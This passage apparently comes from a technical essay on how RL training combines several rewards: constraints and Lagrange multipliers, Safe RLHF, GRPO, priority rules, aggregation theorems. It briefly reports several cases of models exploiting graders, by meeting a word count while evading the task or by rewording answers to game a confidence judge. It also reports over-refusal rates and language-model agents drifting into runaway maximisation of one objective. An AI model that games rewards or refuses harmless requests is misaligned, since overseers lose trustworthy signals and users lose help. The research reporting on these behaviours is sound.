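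*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still identifies the lag between multiplier and policy as the root cause of instability. *CSPO* (2026) found that a standard constrained learner often became too cautious if the multiplier λ started high, and broke the limit for long periods or oscillated if λ started low. A designer who uses constraints no longer has to choose the weight itself, but still has to choose its starting value and step size.

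Some limits are impossible to meet. Suppose the designer demands at most 1% harmful answers, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. With η at 2, λ rises by 0.02 at every step without end. Helpfulness counts for less and less, and the model learns to avoid whatever the grader might flag. Developers usually cap λ, but once λ reaches the cap, the constraint acts as a fixed weight again. The convergence theory assumes this case does not arise. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) cites a Slater-type condition, which roughly means that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

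Limits that are each reasonable can cause trouble when combined. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that adding constraints can split the acceptable policies into separate regions. A learner that changes gradually then cannot get from one region to another, and it stops improving at its main task. The paper's remedies include a further constraint that requires success at the task. It also describes earlier work that automatically softens a constraint if the agent has not met it after a given time.

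### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A chatbot fails when either helpfulness or harmlessness dominates its training. If it learns only to be helpful, it will explain how to commit a crime, a failure called harmful compliance. If it learns only to be harmless, it can score perfectly by refusing everything, including a question about how to kill a computer process. This is called over-refusal.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Safe RLHF*, was the first to apply constrained reinforcement learning to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. They asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities separately. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the more harmless one, so a worker who must pick a single better answer has to decide alone which quality matters more. Workers agreed with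 each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the safety judgements. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. They then maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, and divided the combined advantage by 1 + λ to keep the size of the updates steady. When λ is 3, for example, a quarter of the weight is on helpfulness and three quarters on safety.

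They compared this with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the moving multiplier on both qualities, according to GPT-4's comparisons. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the group's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also preferred the final model's answers for helpfulness, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

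The drop to 2.45% can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also brought new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts with which researchers had provoked harmful answers. The limit also allows individual harmful answers, because it applies only to the average. Dai and colleagues first wrote a constraint on every answer, but replaced it because it was hard to enforce. In the second and third rounds they required an average cost of at most −3, which nine answers at −4 and one clearly harmful answer at +6 would meet exactly.

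Later work has tried to fix this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and presents a method that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other successors, including one that constrains the whole distribution of costs and one that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates text. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies limits to individual training examples. It also notes that most of this research measures helpfulness and harmlessness on the same prompts, which makes it easy to overlook refusals of harmless prompts.

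### A ceiling as well as a floor

A weighted sum always rewards more of every term, even when a term has stopped measuring anything useful. Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to determine when training should stop. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One measured how closely the wording matched what a person had written, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. As each reward rose, an average of separate quality measures first rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point.

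In their best method, the model had to bring both rewards to their proxy points and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Because the target is exact, the multiplier can turn negative when a reward overshoots, and training then pushes that reward back down. The researchers allowed every approach ten preliminary runs, and this method and a variant with minimum levels scored higher than training with fixed weights. Setting the targets 10% too low or too high made the results worse. When training ran three times as long, the constrained model maintained its performance better than the one with fixed weights, which the researchers had tuned for the original duration.

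One constrained version, which simply added ceilings to the usual weighted sum, made training unstable and gave poorer results. The experiments used one small model, two rewards and automatic measures in place of human judges. Finding a proxy point also requires some measurement of the quality the designer cares about, and proxies would be less necessary if that quality were easy to measure. The two points also depended on each other, since targets that allowed for the correlation between the rewards did better than targets found one at a time.

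### When the limit never reaches the model

Adding a multiplier to GRPO can have no effect at all. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows why. Let p be a grader's estimate of the probability that an answer to a dangerous request is harmful. The reward is 1 − p, and the constraint subtracts a further λp, so the total is

1 − (1 + λ)p

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the factor 1 + λ cancels, just as the weight on brevity did when every answer was wrong. In Han's experiments the multiplier rose above 3 without making the model any safer. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids the cancellation by standardising each term before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with weights. Another solution is to leave out the division.

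The second fault lies in the grader. GRPO can reinforce the better answers in a group as long as the grader ranks them correctly, but the multiplier compares the grader's average with the limit, so the average has to be right too. If the limit is d and the grader overstates the rate by b, training steers towards a true rate of d − b. Han set limits of 10% on both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, and used an open model as the grader. The grader overstated the rate of unnecessary refusals by 16 percentage points, which put the target at −6%. Because a rate can't be negative, the multiplier on refusals kept climbing, to between 1.5 and 3, although the true rate was about 2%. This pressure against refusing worked against the limit on harm.

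Han corrected the averages with a few hundred labelled answers and kept the raw scores for ranking. A small model that reads images and text gave these results on about 1,000 adversarial prompts, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% |
| Limits, with the total standardised | 10.2% |
| Limits, with each term standardised | 7.6% |
| The same, with a corrected grader | 4.8% |

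Harm fell in every run with the corrected grader. On a separate set of attacks hidden in images, it fell from 28.9% to 12.8%. Unnecessary refusals rose slightly, from 1.3% to 4.0%, on 100 harmless queries that look risky, and stayed at or below 2% on a larger set of 400.

Harm rates on new prompts did not match the limits. With limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, the rates on the test prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Lower limits led to less harm, but the last rate was above its limit. Part of the improvement may also be overshoot. In one corrected run, the true harm rate in the last quarter of training was 3.2%, far below the permitted 10%, while the multipliers on harm still averaged about 1.9 across the runs. With longer training, λ might have fallen and harm might have risen again.

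### Strict priority

Some designers want safety to come first and refuse to set any rate at which it can be traded for other objectives. The formal version is lexicographic priority, which ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words. The second objective matters only between policies that tie on the first.

This gives absurd results when the first objective can always improve a little. Suppose an answer has a 1% risk of causing harm, and each added warning halves the remaining risk but takes away a tenth of the answer's helpfulness:

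| Warnings | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0 |

Strict priority always favours another warning, so all the helpfulness is lost for a gain of less than 0.01 in safety. The second objective would matter only if options tied on the first, and they never do. The result is the same as a corner solution, although here the designer specified it.

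Thresholded priority repairs this by treating all values above a threshold as equal. With a threshold of 0.999, answers with four or more warnings tie on safety, and the one with four is chosen because it is the most helpful. With a threshold of 0.99, the answer without warnings is safe enough. As with a constraint, the designer has to set the level. If no policy can reach the threshold, the first objective alone again determines the choice.

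A large weight can work like a priority rule if the first objective is pass-or-fail. If safe answers earn 2 points and helpfulness adds between 0 and 1, no unsafe answer can outscore a safe one. When every answer in a group is safe, GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards gives helpfulness its full effect. But if the safety score is continuous, a large weight would magnify chance differences between equally safe answers, and helpfulness would rarely count. Giving an objective priority when comparing single answers also doesn't guarantee that it has priority when comparing averages. In the earlier example, the terse, less accurate model had the higher average total.

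### Three tiers of principles in Beam

Reflection ranked the principles for its Beam model in three tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant are invariants, which no instruction may override. Accuracy and following instructions are commitments that the model should always try to keep. Helpfulness, which includes style and thoroughness, is a default that applies unless an instruction overrides it.

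The tiers describe how the finished model should behave. In training, each principle had its own tasks and rewards, and the mix of tasks acted as weights. Safety tasks were a fixed 5% of the mix. The model passed a safety task if it refused or redirected a harmful request, or answered a harmless one. There were five harmful requests for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed five out of six safety tasks.

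Reflection reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%, both relative to the fine-tuned model. The lopsided mix probably contributed. A later stage, which merged Beam with a separately trained model, reversed much of the shift, with changes of −4.4% and +9.9%. Together, the two stages left refusals of harmful requests about 3.5% higher and answers to harmless ones about 1.6% lower. The released model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones, so the top tier has not overridden everything below it. In early versions, increasing the model's size from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data and training method also cut over-refusal by almost half, but the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%.

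### Full marks or nothing

A prompt can contain many requirements, for instance on tone, length and content. Averaging the scores for each requirement lets a model make up for failing a hard one by satisfying easy ones. With 22 requirements, an answer that meets all but the hardest still scores 0.95. Reflection instead gave a reward of 1 if an answer met every requirement, and 0 otherwise. On tasks with about 22 requirements on average, it found that the model completed more tasks in full with this rule than with averaged scores or a blend of the two.

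The rule also stops a model from earning reward by satisfying one grader and failing another. For constraints that a program can check, such as a word count, an answer had to pass both the program and a judge that checked whether it addressed the user's request. When Reflection used the program alone, the model met the constraint but evaded the task.

All-or-nothing rewards discard a lot of information. An answer that meets 21 requirements gets the same zero as one that meets none. If a model meets each of 22 requirements independently with a given probability, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one full success falls steeply:

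| Chance of meeting each requirement | Full success in one rollout | At least one in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.8% | 81% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 70% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts with no successes, whereas averaged scores would still separate the better attempts from the worse ones. The rule therefore suits a model that already comes close to succeeding, and Beam had learned to follow instructions before this training began. Averaging may be better for a weaker model, at least at first. Sparse rewards can still produce large gains, though. On programming problems, where an answer earned nothing unless it passed every test, Beam reliably solved about 10% at the start of training and 70% at the end.

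For reports, spreadsheets and other office documents, Reflection combined weights with a threshold. A judge scored each requirement, and a document earned a reward of 1 if its weighted total was above the threshold. A document can therefore pass with minor faults, but the model earns no extra reward for improving one that already passes. Reflection experimented to find a threshold that made learning stable and effective.

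### The value of not answering

Reflection gave 1 point for a correct answer to a factual question, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer. If the model would be right with probability p, answering scores p on average, so it beats declining only when p is above 0.5. The score for declining sets the trade-off between the two choices, but a designer can also read it as the minimum confidence for answering. Raising it to 0.8 would make answering the better choice only when p is above 0.8.

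During training, confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same. Before training, when the model reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it had declined after brief reasoning. After training, it did so for 12%. An earlier version of the reward had five levels and also distinguished confident from hedged answers. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, so the model learned to exploit the reward by changing how it phrased its answers.

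### Questions nobody needed

In other training tasks, Beam worked with a simulated user who did not reveal everything at the start, so it had to ask follow-up questions. Reflection then noticed that the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The habit had spread between tasks, much as the goblins did in ChatGPT.

Reflection added two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One checked for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions and self-praise. The other checked for missing content, such as when the model asked for clarification instead of answering, or refused without justification. Using both guards against the model avoiding one penalty by incurring the other, as Han's two limits do for harm and refusal. Reflection set the strength of each penalty according to how often human reviewers agreed with the grader, then multiplied the reward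 by the resulting factors. It reports that this reduced the unwanted questions but doesn't say by how much.

If a grader's factor is 0.5, an answer worth 0.8 loses 0.4 and one worth 0.2 loses 0.1, so the penalty is large even for an excellent answer, which could still score well after a small fixed deduction. Multiplication is safe only when the reward cannot be negative. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), which scales down a robot's reward when it breaks a constraint, explains why. Halving a reward of −2 gives −1, so breaking the constraint would make the robot's other penalties smaller. Beam's conversation reward runs from 0 to 1, so the factors can only lower it.

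## Would another way of combining the rewards help, and must they become one number?

A constraint protects an objective only if the designer can specify an acceptable level for it. Some formulas for combining rewards don't need that level, because a one-point gain raises the combined reward more when it goes to an objective with a low score.

### Three outcomes, six rules

Suppose a model can reach three outcomes, which score (9, 1), (5, 5) and (4, 7) on two objectives rated from 0 to 10. With equal weights the sums are 10, 10 and 11, so (4, 7) wins, and the lopsided (9, 1) ties with the even (5, 5).

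The minimum uses only the lower score, which is 1, 5 or 4, so (5, 5) wins. Raising the higher score does not change the result, so (5, 5) ties with (5, 10).

Under the Chebyshev rule with an ideal outcome of (10, 10), the largest shortfalls are 9, 5 and 6, and (5, 5) wins again because its shortfall is smallest. The rule is awkward to train with, since only the worst objective affects an update and a different objective may be the worst one at the next. A smooth version lets both shortfalls, d₁ and d₂, count:

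μ ln(exp(d₁/μ) + exp(d₂/μ))

At μ = 1 this gives 9.0, 5.7 and 6.0, close to the plain Chebyshev rule. At μ = 3 it gives 9.2, 7.1 and 6.9, so (4, 7) wins. The larger μ is, the more the rule behaves like a sum. Jiang and colleagues used a smooth version in their simulated city because some of the fronts there have dents.

Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks outcomes in the same order as multiplying the scores. The products are 9, 25 and 28, so (4, 7) ranks first. This method weighs proportional changes, and going from (5, 5) to (4, 7) lowers one score by a fifth but raises the other by two-fifths.

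The table also includes the log-sigmoid rule, which compares each score with a reference value, here 5. The last two columns show the results when the designer changes how the second objective is measured and adjusts the ideal and the reference to match.

| Rule | (9, 1) | (5, 5) | (4, 7) | Winner | Winner with second score divided by 10 | Winner with 10 added to second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
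| Sum | 10 | 10 | 11 | (4, 7) | (9, 1) | (4, 7) |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | 4 | (5, 5) | (4, 7) | (9, 1) |
| Chebyshev (lowest wins) | 9 | 5 | 6 | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Smooth Chebyshev, μ = 1 (lowest wins) | 9.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.20 | 3.22 | 3.33 | (4, 7) | (4, 7) | (9, 1) |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 5 | −4.04 | −1.39 | −1.44 | (5, 5) | (9, 1) | (5, 5) |

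Only the sum of logarithms is unaffected by the change of unit, because dividing a score by 10 subtracts ln 10 from every total. But it depends on where zero lies, and it is undefined for scores of zero or below, which rules out most penalties. A designer who replaces the sum with another rule therefore still has to choose scales. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) calls this the calibration problem and lists it as unsolved.

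### Good on both counts

The log-sigmoid rule is meant for reward-model scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the rule that turns a lead in score into a probability of being preferred. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer to the same prompt, which happens with probability σ(r − r_ref). If the judgements on two qualities are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the probability of being good on both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that product is the reward:

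u = ln σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + ln σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

In the table, the chances of being good on both counts are 1.8%, 25% and 23.7%.

Wang and colleagues compare two answers to show how the transformed reward differs from a plain sum. One beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality, and the other 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Both answers' raw scores add up to the same total, so training on the sum favours neither. The chance of being good on both qualities is 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 1, training on the transformed reward therefore multiplies the first answer's probability relative to the second by about 1.8.

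The transformation also flattens high scores. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on the raw score multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. Training therefore puts less weight on small differences that the reward model probably can't measure.

The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. An answer counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. Training on the transformed rewards produced more wins than training on a weighted sum, even with the best of the nine weights the researchers tried for the sum. When they trained on each quality separately, the transformation also made the model less likely to exploit the reward models by formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.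 The larger model that decided which answers won was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

The reference values act as weights here. Lowering the reference for one quality makes it easier to reach, so training concentrates on the other quality. In the example, raising both references from 5 to 6 makes (4, 7) the winner, because well below the reference the rule is almost a plain sum. The reference also has to suit the prompt. When Wang and colleagues used the same value for every prompt, the results were worse than with the raw reward.

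### Rewards that no longer add up over time

For a language model that receives one reward at the end of its answer, using any of these formulas just changes that reward. Agents that collect rewards over many steps are harder to train with them. Methods such as Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the reward now plus the value of the next situation. This works for a weighted sum, because weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as weighting the totals.

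The recursion fails when the objectives are combined by taking their minimum. Suppose an agent can earn one point on either of two objectives at each step. The minimum for any single step is 0, so these minimums add up to 0. But an agent that alternates for two steps has totals of (1, 1), whose minimum is 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a choice like this to show that the best action may depend on what the agent has already collected. With totals of (3, 0), it should earn its next point on the second objective, and with (0, 3), on the first, even though nothing else about the situation has changed. Treating the running totals as part of the situation repairs the recursion, but gives the agent many more situations to learn about.

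Smith and colleagues leave open whether to transform the reward at each step or the estimated total, although the choice affects the result. If the designer takes the square root of each step's reward, nine steps worth 1 point each give 9, while a single step worth 9 points gives 3. Taking the square root of the total gives 3 in both cases.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, can do without the recursion. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average returns on two objectives and f the function that combines them. Each update follows a weighted sum of the two objectives, whose weights are the slopes of f at the current averages. For the sum of logarithms, the weights are 1/J₁ and 1/J₂, so they shift towards the weaker objective as the averages change. At (9, 1), a point on the second objective counts nine times as much as a point on the first, and at (5, 5) they count equally.

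These weights depend on the true averages, which training can only estimate from a batch of rollouts. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) analyses the resulting error. Suppose the true average return on an objective is 1, and half of all batches give an estimate of 0.5 while the other half give 1.5. The estimates are right on average, but the weights they produce are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of 1. The objective therefore gets a third too much influence on average, and further updates with batches of the same size don't cancel the error.

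Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that because of this bias, existing policy-gradient methods need a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best policy. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many samples, compared with four times in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the number grows as 1/ε². Their own algorithm reaches 1/ε² by drawing batches of random size. A batch has two rollouts half of the time, four a quarter of the time, eight an eighth of the time, and so on up to a cap. The algorithm takes the difference between the estimates from the full batch and from half of it, then multiplies that difference by a factor that makes up for how rarely that batch size occurs. On average, the result equals an estimate from a batch at the cap. With a cap of 1,024 rollouts, the average batch has about ten.

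They also prove that an ordinary batch average is enough if the curvature of f changes smoothly. This covers a family of formulas called α-fair utilities, which add up

J^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over the objectives, provided that every average return stays above some fixed positive level. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum, near α = 1 it behaves like the sum of logarithms, and for very large α it approaches the minimum. Among the three outcomes, (4, 7) wins at α = 2 and (5, 5) at α = 3. The minimum itself has a kink where two scores are equal, so neither proof applies to it. The proofs describe how the number of samples grows as the target gets stricter, and a designer can't read off from them how large the bias will be in a particular run.

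### Objectives with a right amount

Diminishing returns make extra points less valuable, but never harmful. Some objectives instead have a right amount. An animal needs enough water and salt, but too much of either makes it ill. A simple reward for keeping such quantities near their targets, which biologists call homeostasis, is the negative squared distance from the target. With a target of 5 on both objectives, the three outcomes score −32, 0 and −5. The 9 in the first outcome counts against it, whereas a threshold would ignore the excess. An agent with this reward can't make up for too little water by eating more, and it has little left to gain once every quantity is close to its target.

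Smith and colleagues propose a related asymmetry, in which losses count for more than gains of the same size. For example, the function 1 − e^(−x) turns a gain of 2 into +0.86 and a loss of 2 into −6.39. In BreakableBottles, a toy problem about avoiding side effects, an agent with a flexible trade-off of this kind learned faster than one that had to reach a safety threshold before its performance counted. But such an agent can become paralysed, because with many objectives nearly every action harms at least one of them. Under the example function, an action that gains 5 on one objective and loses 1 on another totals −0.73, so the agent would choose to do nothing, which scores 0. Smith and colleagues suggest that these may be good times to ask a person.

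Even if a designer writes down the right shape of objective, a model may not follow it for long. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, placed language models in four simple simulations that each last many steps:

- using a renewable resource without exhausting it
- keeping one quantity near a target
- keeping several quantities near their targets
- balancing objectives that have no upper limit but bring diminishing returns

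The simulations openly reported the score on each objective. The models clearly understood their objectives and often acted sensibly for many steps. Pihlakas and Kuriakose report that the models then reliably began to ignore the targets, push one quantity up without limit, or fall into repetitive oscillations. In tasks with several objectives, the models often ended up maximising only one.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, tests whether the old worry about agents that maximise one quantity without limit still applies to language models. Many people had assumed that it doesn't, because these models learn to predict text. The failures had a consistent direction, whereas a model that was simply losing track of the conversation would probably start to act randomly. One hypothesis is that a model increasingly imitates its own recent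 actions instead of following its instructions, so a few steps of harvesting make further harvesting more likely. An explicit hint to balance the objectives helped considerably, though models still occasionally failed after a well-balanced start.

These experiments tested how models act on objectives described to them. A different experiment would be needed to find out whether training a model on homeostatic rewards removes the drift. The results still mean that a designer should test for balance over hundreds of steps, because the first few dozen can look perfect.

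### Is one reward enough?

All of these formulas produce a single number. A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues objects that an agent which computes a vector of values V and then maximises S(V) is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter still sees advantages in keeping the vector, because people can inspect it and can change S while the agent is running.

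A public dispute over whether intelligent systems need more than one reward began when *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The paper defines a reward as a single number that the agent receives at each step, and states that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. In the essay *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, critics of this view recall that Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, told them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

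The best evidence for the proposal comes from games. AlphaZero received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing, with no reward before the end. From these results it learned how to balance attack against defence, and influence against territory, in a given position, although nobody had given it weights for them. A chatbot has no such final result from which to learn how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

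Silver and colleagues also separate their hypothesis from the broader claim that rewards can represent every possible goal. Theirs concerns the abilities an agent acquires while pursuing any one goal in a rich enough world. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to perceive, plan and remember. Their hypothesis could be true even if a single reward were a poor way to tell a machine what people want.

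Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue mainly that a single number cannot always replace several rewards. Weighted sums miss outcomes in the concave parts of a Pareto front, although this matters less when policies may randomise and only averages count. A single number also cannot, in general, represent a strict priority order. The paper adds a biological argument that evolution may have one objective, reproduction, but the animals it produced have many. The value the brain assigns to food rises with hunger, so even if the brain compared everything on one scale, the weights would keep changing.

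Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when people change their priorities, whereas one that has only ever seen the total has to learn again. Separate values also help explain a bad decision, because people can see which objective the agent gave up and what it would have done under a different trade-off. In one example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. With separate values, the system could detect that it is uncertain about this trade-off, and ask a person or shut down safely. It would have a harder time detecting this from a total alone. Vamplew and colleagues admit that separate objectives would not guarantee control over a system more intelligent than its overseers.

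### The best case for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum is the only acceptable way to combine preferences. The theorem is about lotteries, options whose outcomes depend on chance. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it with these premises:

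1. Each objective's preferences between lotteries are rational in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They rank all lotteries consistently. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better (this is called independence). And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
2. The combined preferences are rational in the same sense.
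3. If every objective is indifferent between two lotteries, so are the combined preferences.

It follows that the combined value of any lottery is a constant plus a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every situation. The first premise implies that a lottery's value under each objective is the average of some score. The third implies that the combined value can depend only on these averages. The second implies that the combined value of a coin toss between two options must be the average of their combined values, and only weighted sums plus a constant treat all mixtures this way.

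Anyone who prefers the minimum has to give up one of these premises. A coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives each objective an average of 5, so for each objective the toss is as good as a certain (5, 5). By the third premise, the two must then be equally good overall. A designer who wants every outcome to be balanced will reject that conclusion, and with it the third premise. A designer who cares about the minimum of the averages can accept it but violates independence, which requires that replacing one side of a coin toss with something equally good changes nothing. She considers (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally good because each has a minimum of 1, yet a toss between (9, 1) and itself has a minimum average of 1, while a toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has a minimum average of 5.

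The premises require each reward term to already express how much a gamble is worth under its objective, and most terms, such as a token count, don't. If cutting an answer from 200 tokens to 100 matters more to users than cutting it from 1,000 to 900, the designer has to apply a nonlinear function to the count before adding it to anything. Adding up logarithms or log-sigmoid scores for each answer is therefore compatible with the theorem, because these rules transform each term separately and then sum the results, but taking the minimum of the terms is not.

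The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. A von Neumann–Morgenstern score has no natural unit, so doubling one score and halving its weight describes the same preferences. The weights can even be negative. Pitis keeps the third premise weak so that the combination may go against a sociopath's preferences when everyone else is indifferent. Ruling out negative weights requires a stronger premise about what happens when the objectives agree. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes, and it fails when they don't.

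### What a reward for each step can express

Skalse and Abate prove a counterpart of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. It concerns Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. If a single Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several objectives, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards also gives that order. Except in trivial cases, no Markovian reward can give the same ranking as taking the minimum of the objectives, putting them in strict priority order, counting how many thresholds a policy reaches, or maximising one objective once another has reached its threshold.

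The result depends on requiring the reward to rank every policy. If the reward only has to make one particular policy the best, some Markovian reward can do that, as long as the policy never randomises and doesn't depend on the past. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training in a complex world rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly.

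They reach a similar conclusion about risk. Many people would choose a policy that reliably earns 5 points over one that earns 11 half of the time and otherwise nothing, although the second averages 5.5. A common way to express such caution is to apply a curve to the total return, and no Markovian reward can represent that except in the trivial case of a straight line. Silver and colleagues can still list attitudes to risk among the things a single reward can represent, because their definition lets the environment use the agent's entire history. It could give no reward until the end and then give the logarithm of the total.

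A reward cannot express the minimum of several average outcomes, even if it depends on the entire history. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its average reward is halfway between theirs, but the minimum of its average outcomes can be higher than either policy achieves alone. A reward also cannot express a limit on the average rate of harmful answers, which is one reason constrained methods need a multiplier that changes during training.

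Pitis shows that time can cause trouble even for a plain sum. In his example, an agent chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value per day. Adding up the two gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
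| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it puts off work again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that when objectives can have any discount rates, no Markovian reward can combine them and both satisfy Harsanyi's premises and keep today's plan attractive tomorrow.

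Pitis fixes the problem by having the agent remember one extra number per objective, its current weight. After each day, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor, so after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and another day of play followed by work is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. A drawback is that the preferences of the first day decide everything that follows, so Pitis also proposes letting old weights fade gradually. The problem doesn't arise when all objectives have the same discount rate, and he regards his results as justifying the weighted sum in that case.

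### Votes instead of weights

Since Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, an objective can still dominate just because its numbers are larger. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, faced this problem when they trained agents to act under uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct. Each theory scores the agent's actions and has a credence, the probability that it is right. Weighting the scores by credence works only if the theories share a unit, and nobody knows how to convert a utilitarian's count of harms into violations of a duty. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not on the size of its numbers.

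In their first method, Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode and learns to spend it for or against actions. The agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting votes by credence. They tested this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless the agent intervenes at the expense of somebody else. When the agent had one decision to make, it always followed the theory with the higher credence, whether the trolley threatened two people or many. There was no later decision to save votes for, so each theory spent its whole budget on the action it ranked highest. For the same reason, the agent almost never chose a compromise that was neither theory's first choice.

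Their second method, variance voting, takes the scores themselves as votes after subtracting each theory's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In one test the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group, here ten people. The last column standardises the scores for this one decision and gives both theories a credence of 50%:

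| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | +0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley wins although neither theory ranks it first. Adding the raw scores would also select it. But if the utilitarian scores were expressed in millionths of a harm, the raw sum would favour pushing the man, while the combined votes would not change. The full method averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a theory still has more influence in situations where more is at stake under that theory.

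One fault of variance voting is that an option every theory ranks last can change the result. Suppose the agent can either divert the trolley from ten people towards one or do nothing. The utilitarian theory scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −10, while the duty-based theory scores them at −1 and 0. With the scores standardised for this decision alone, the agent diverts the trolley if the utilitarian theory has a credence above 50%. Now suppose there is also a doomsday button, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the duty-based one. Both theories rank it last, but it increases the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores far more, so the standardised difference between the other two options shrinks more for the utilitarian theory. The credence needed to divert the trolley rises to 77%.

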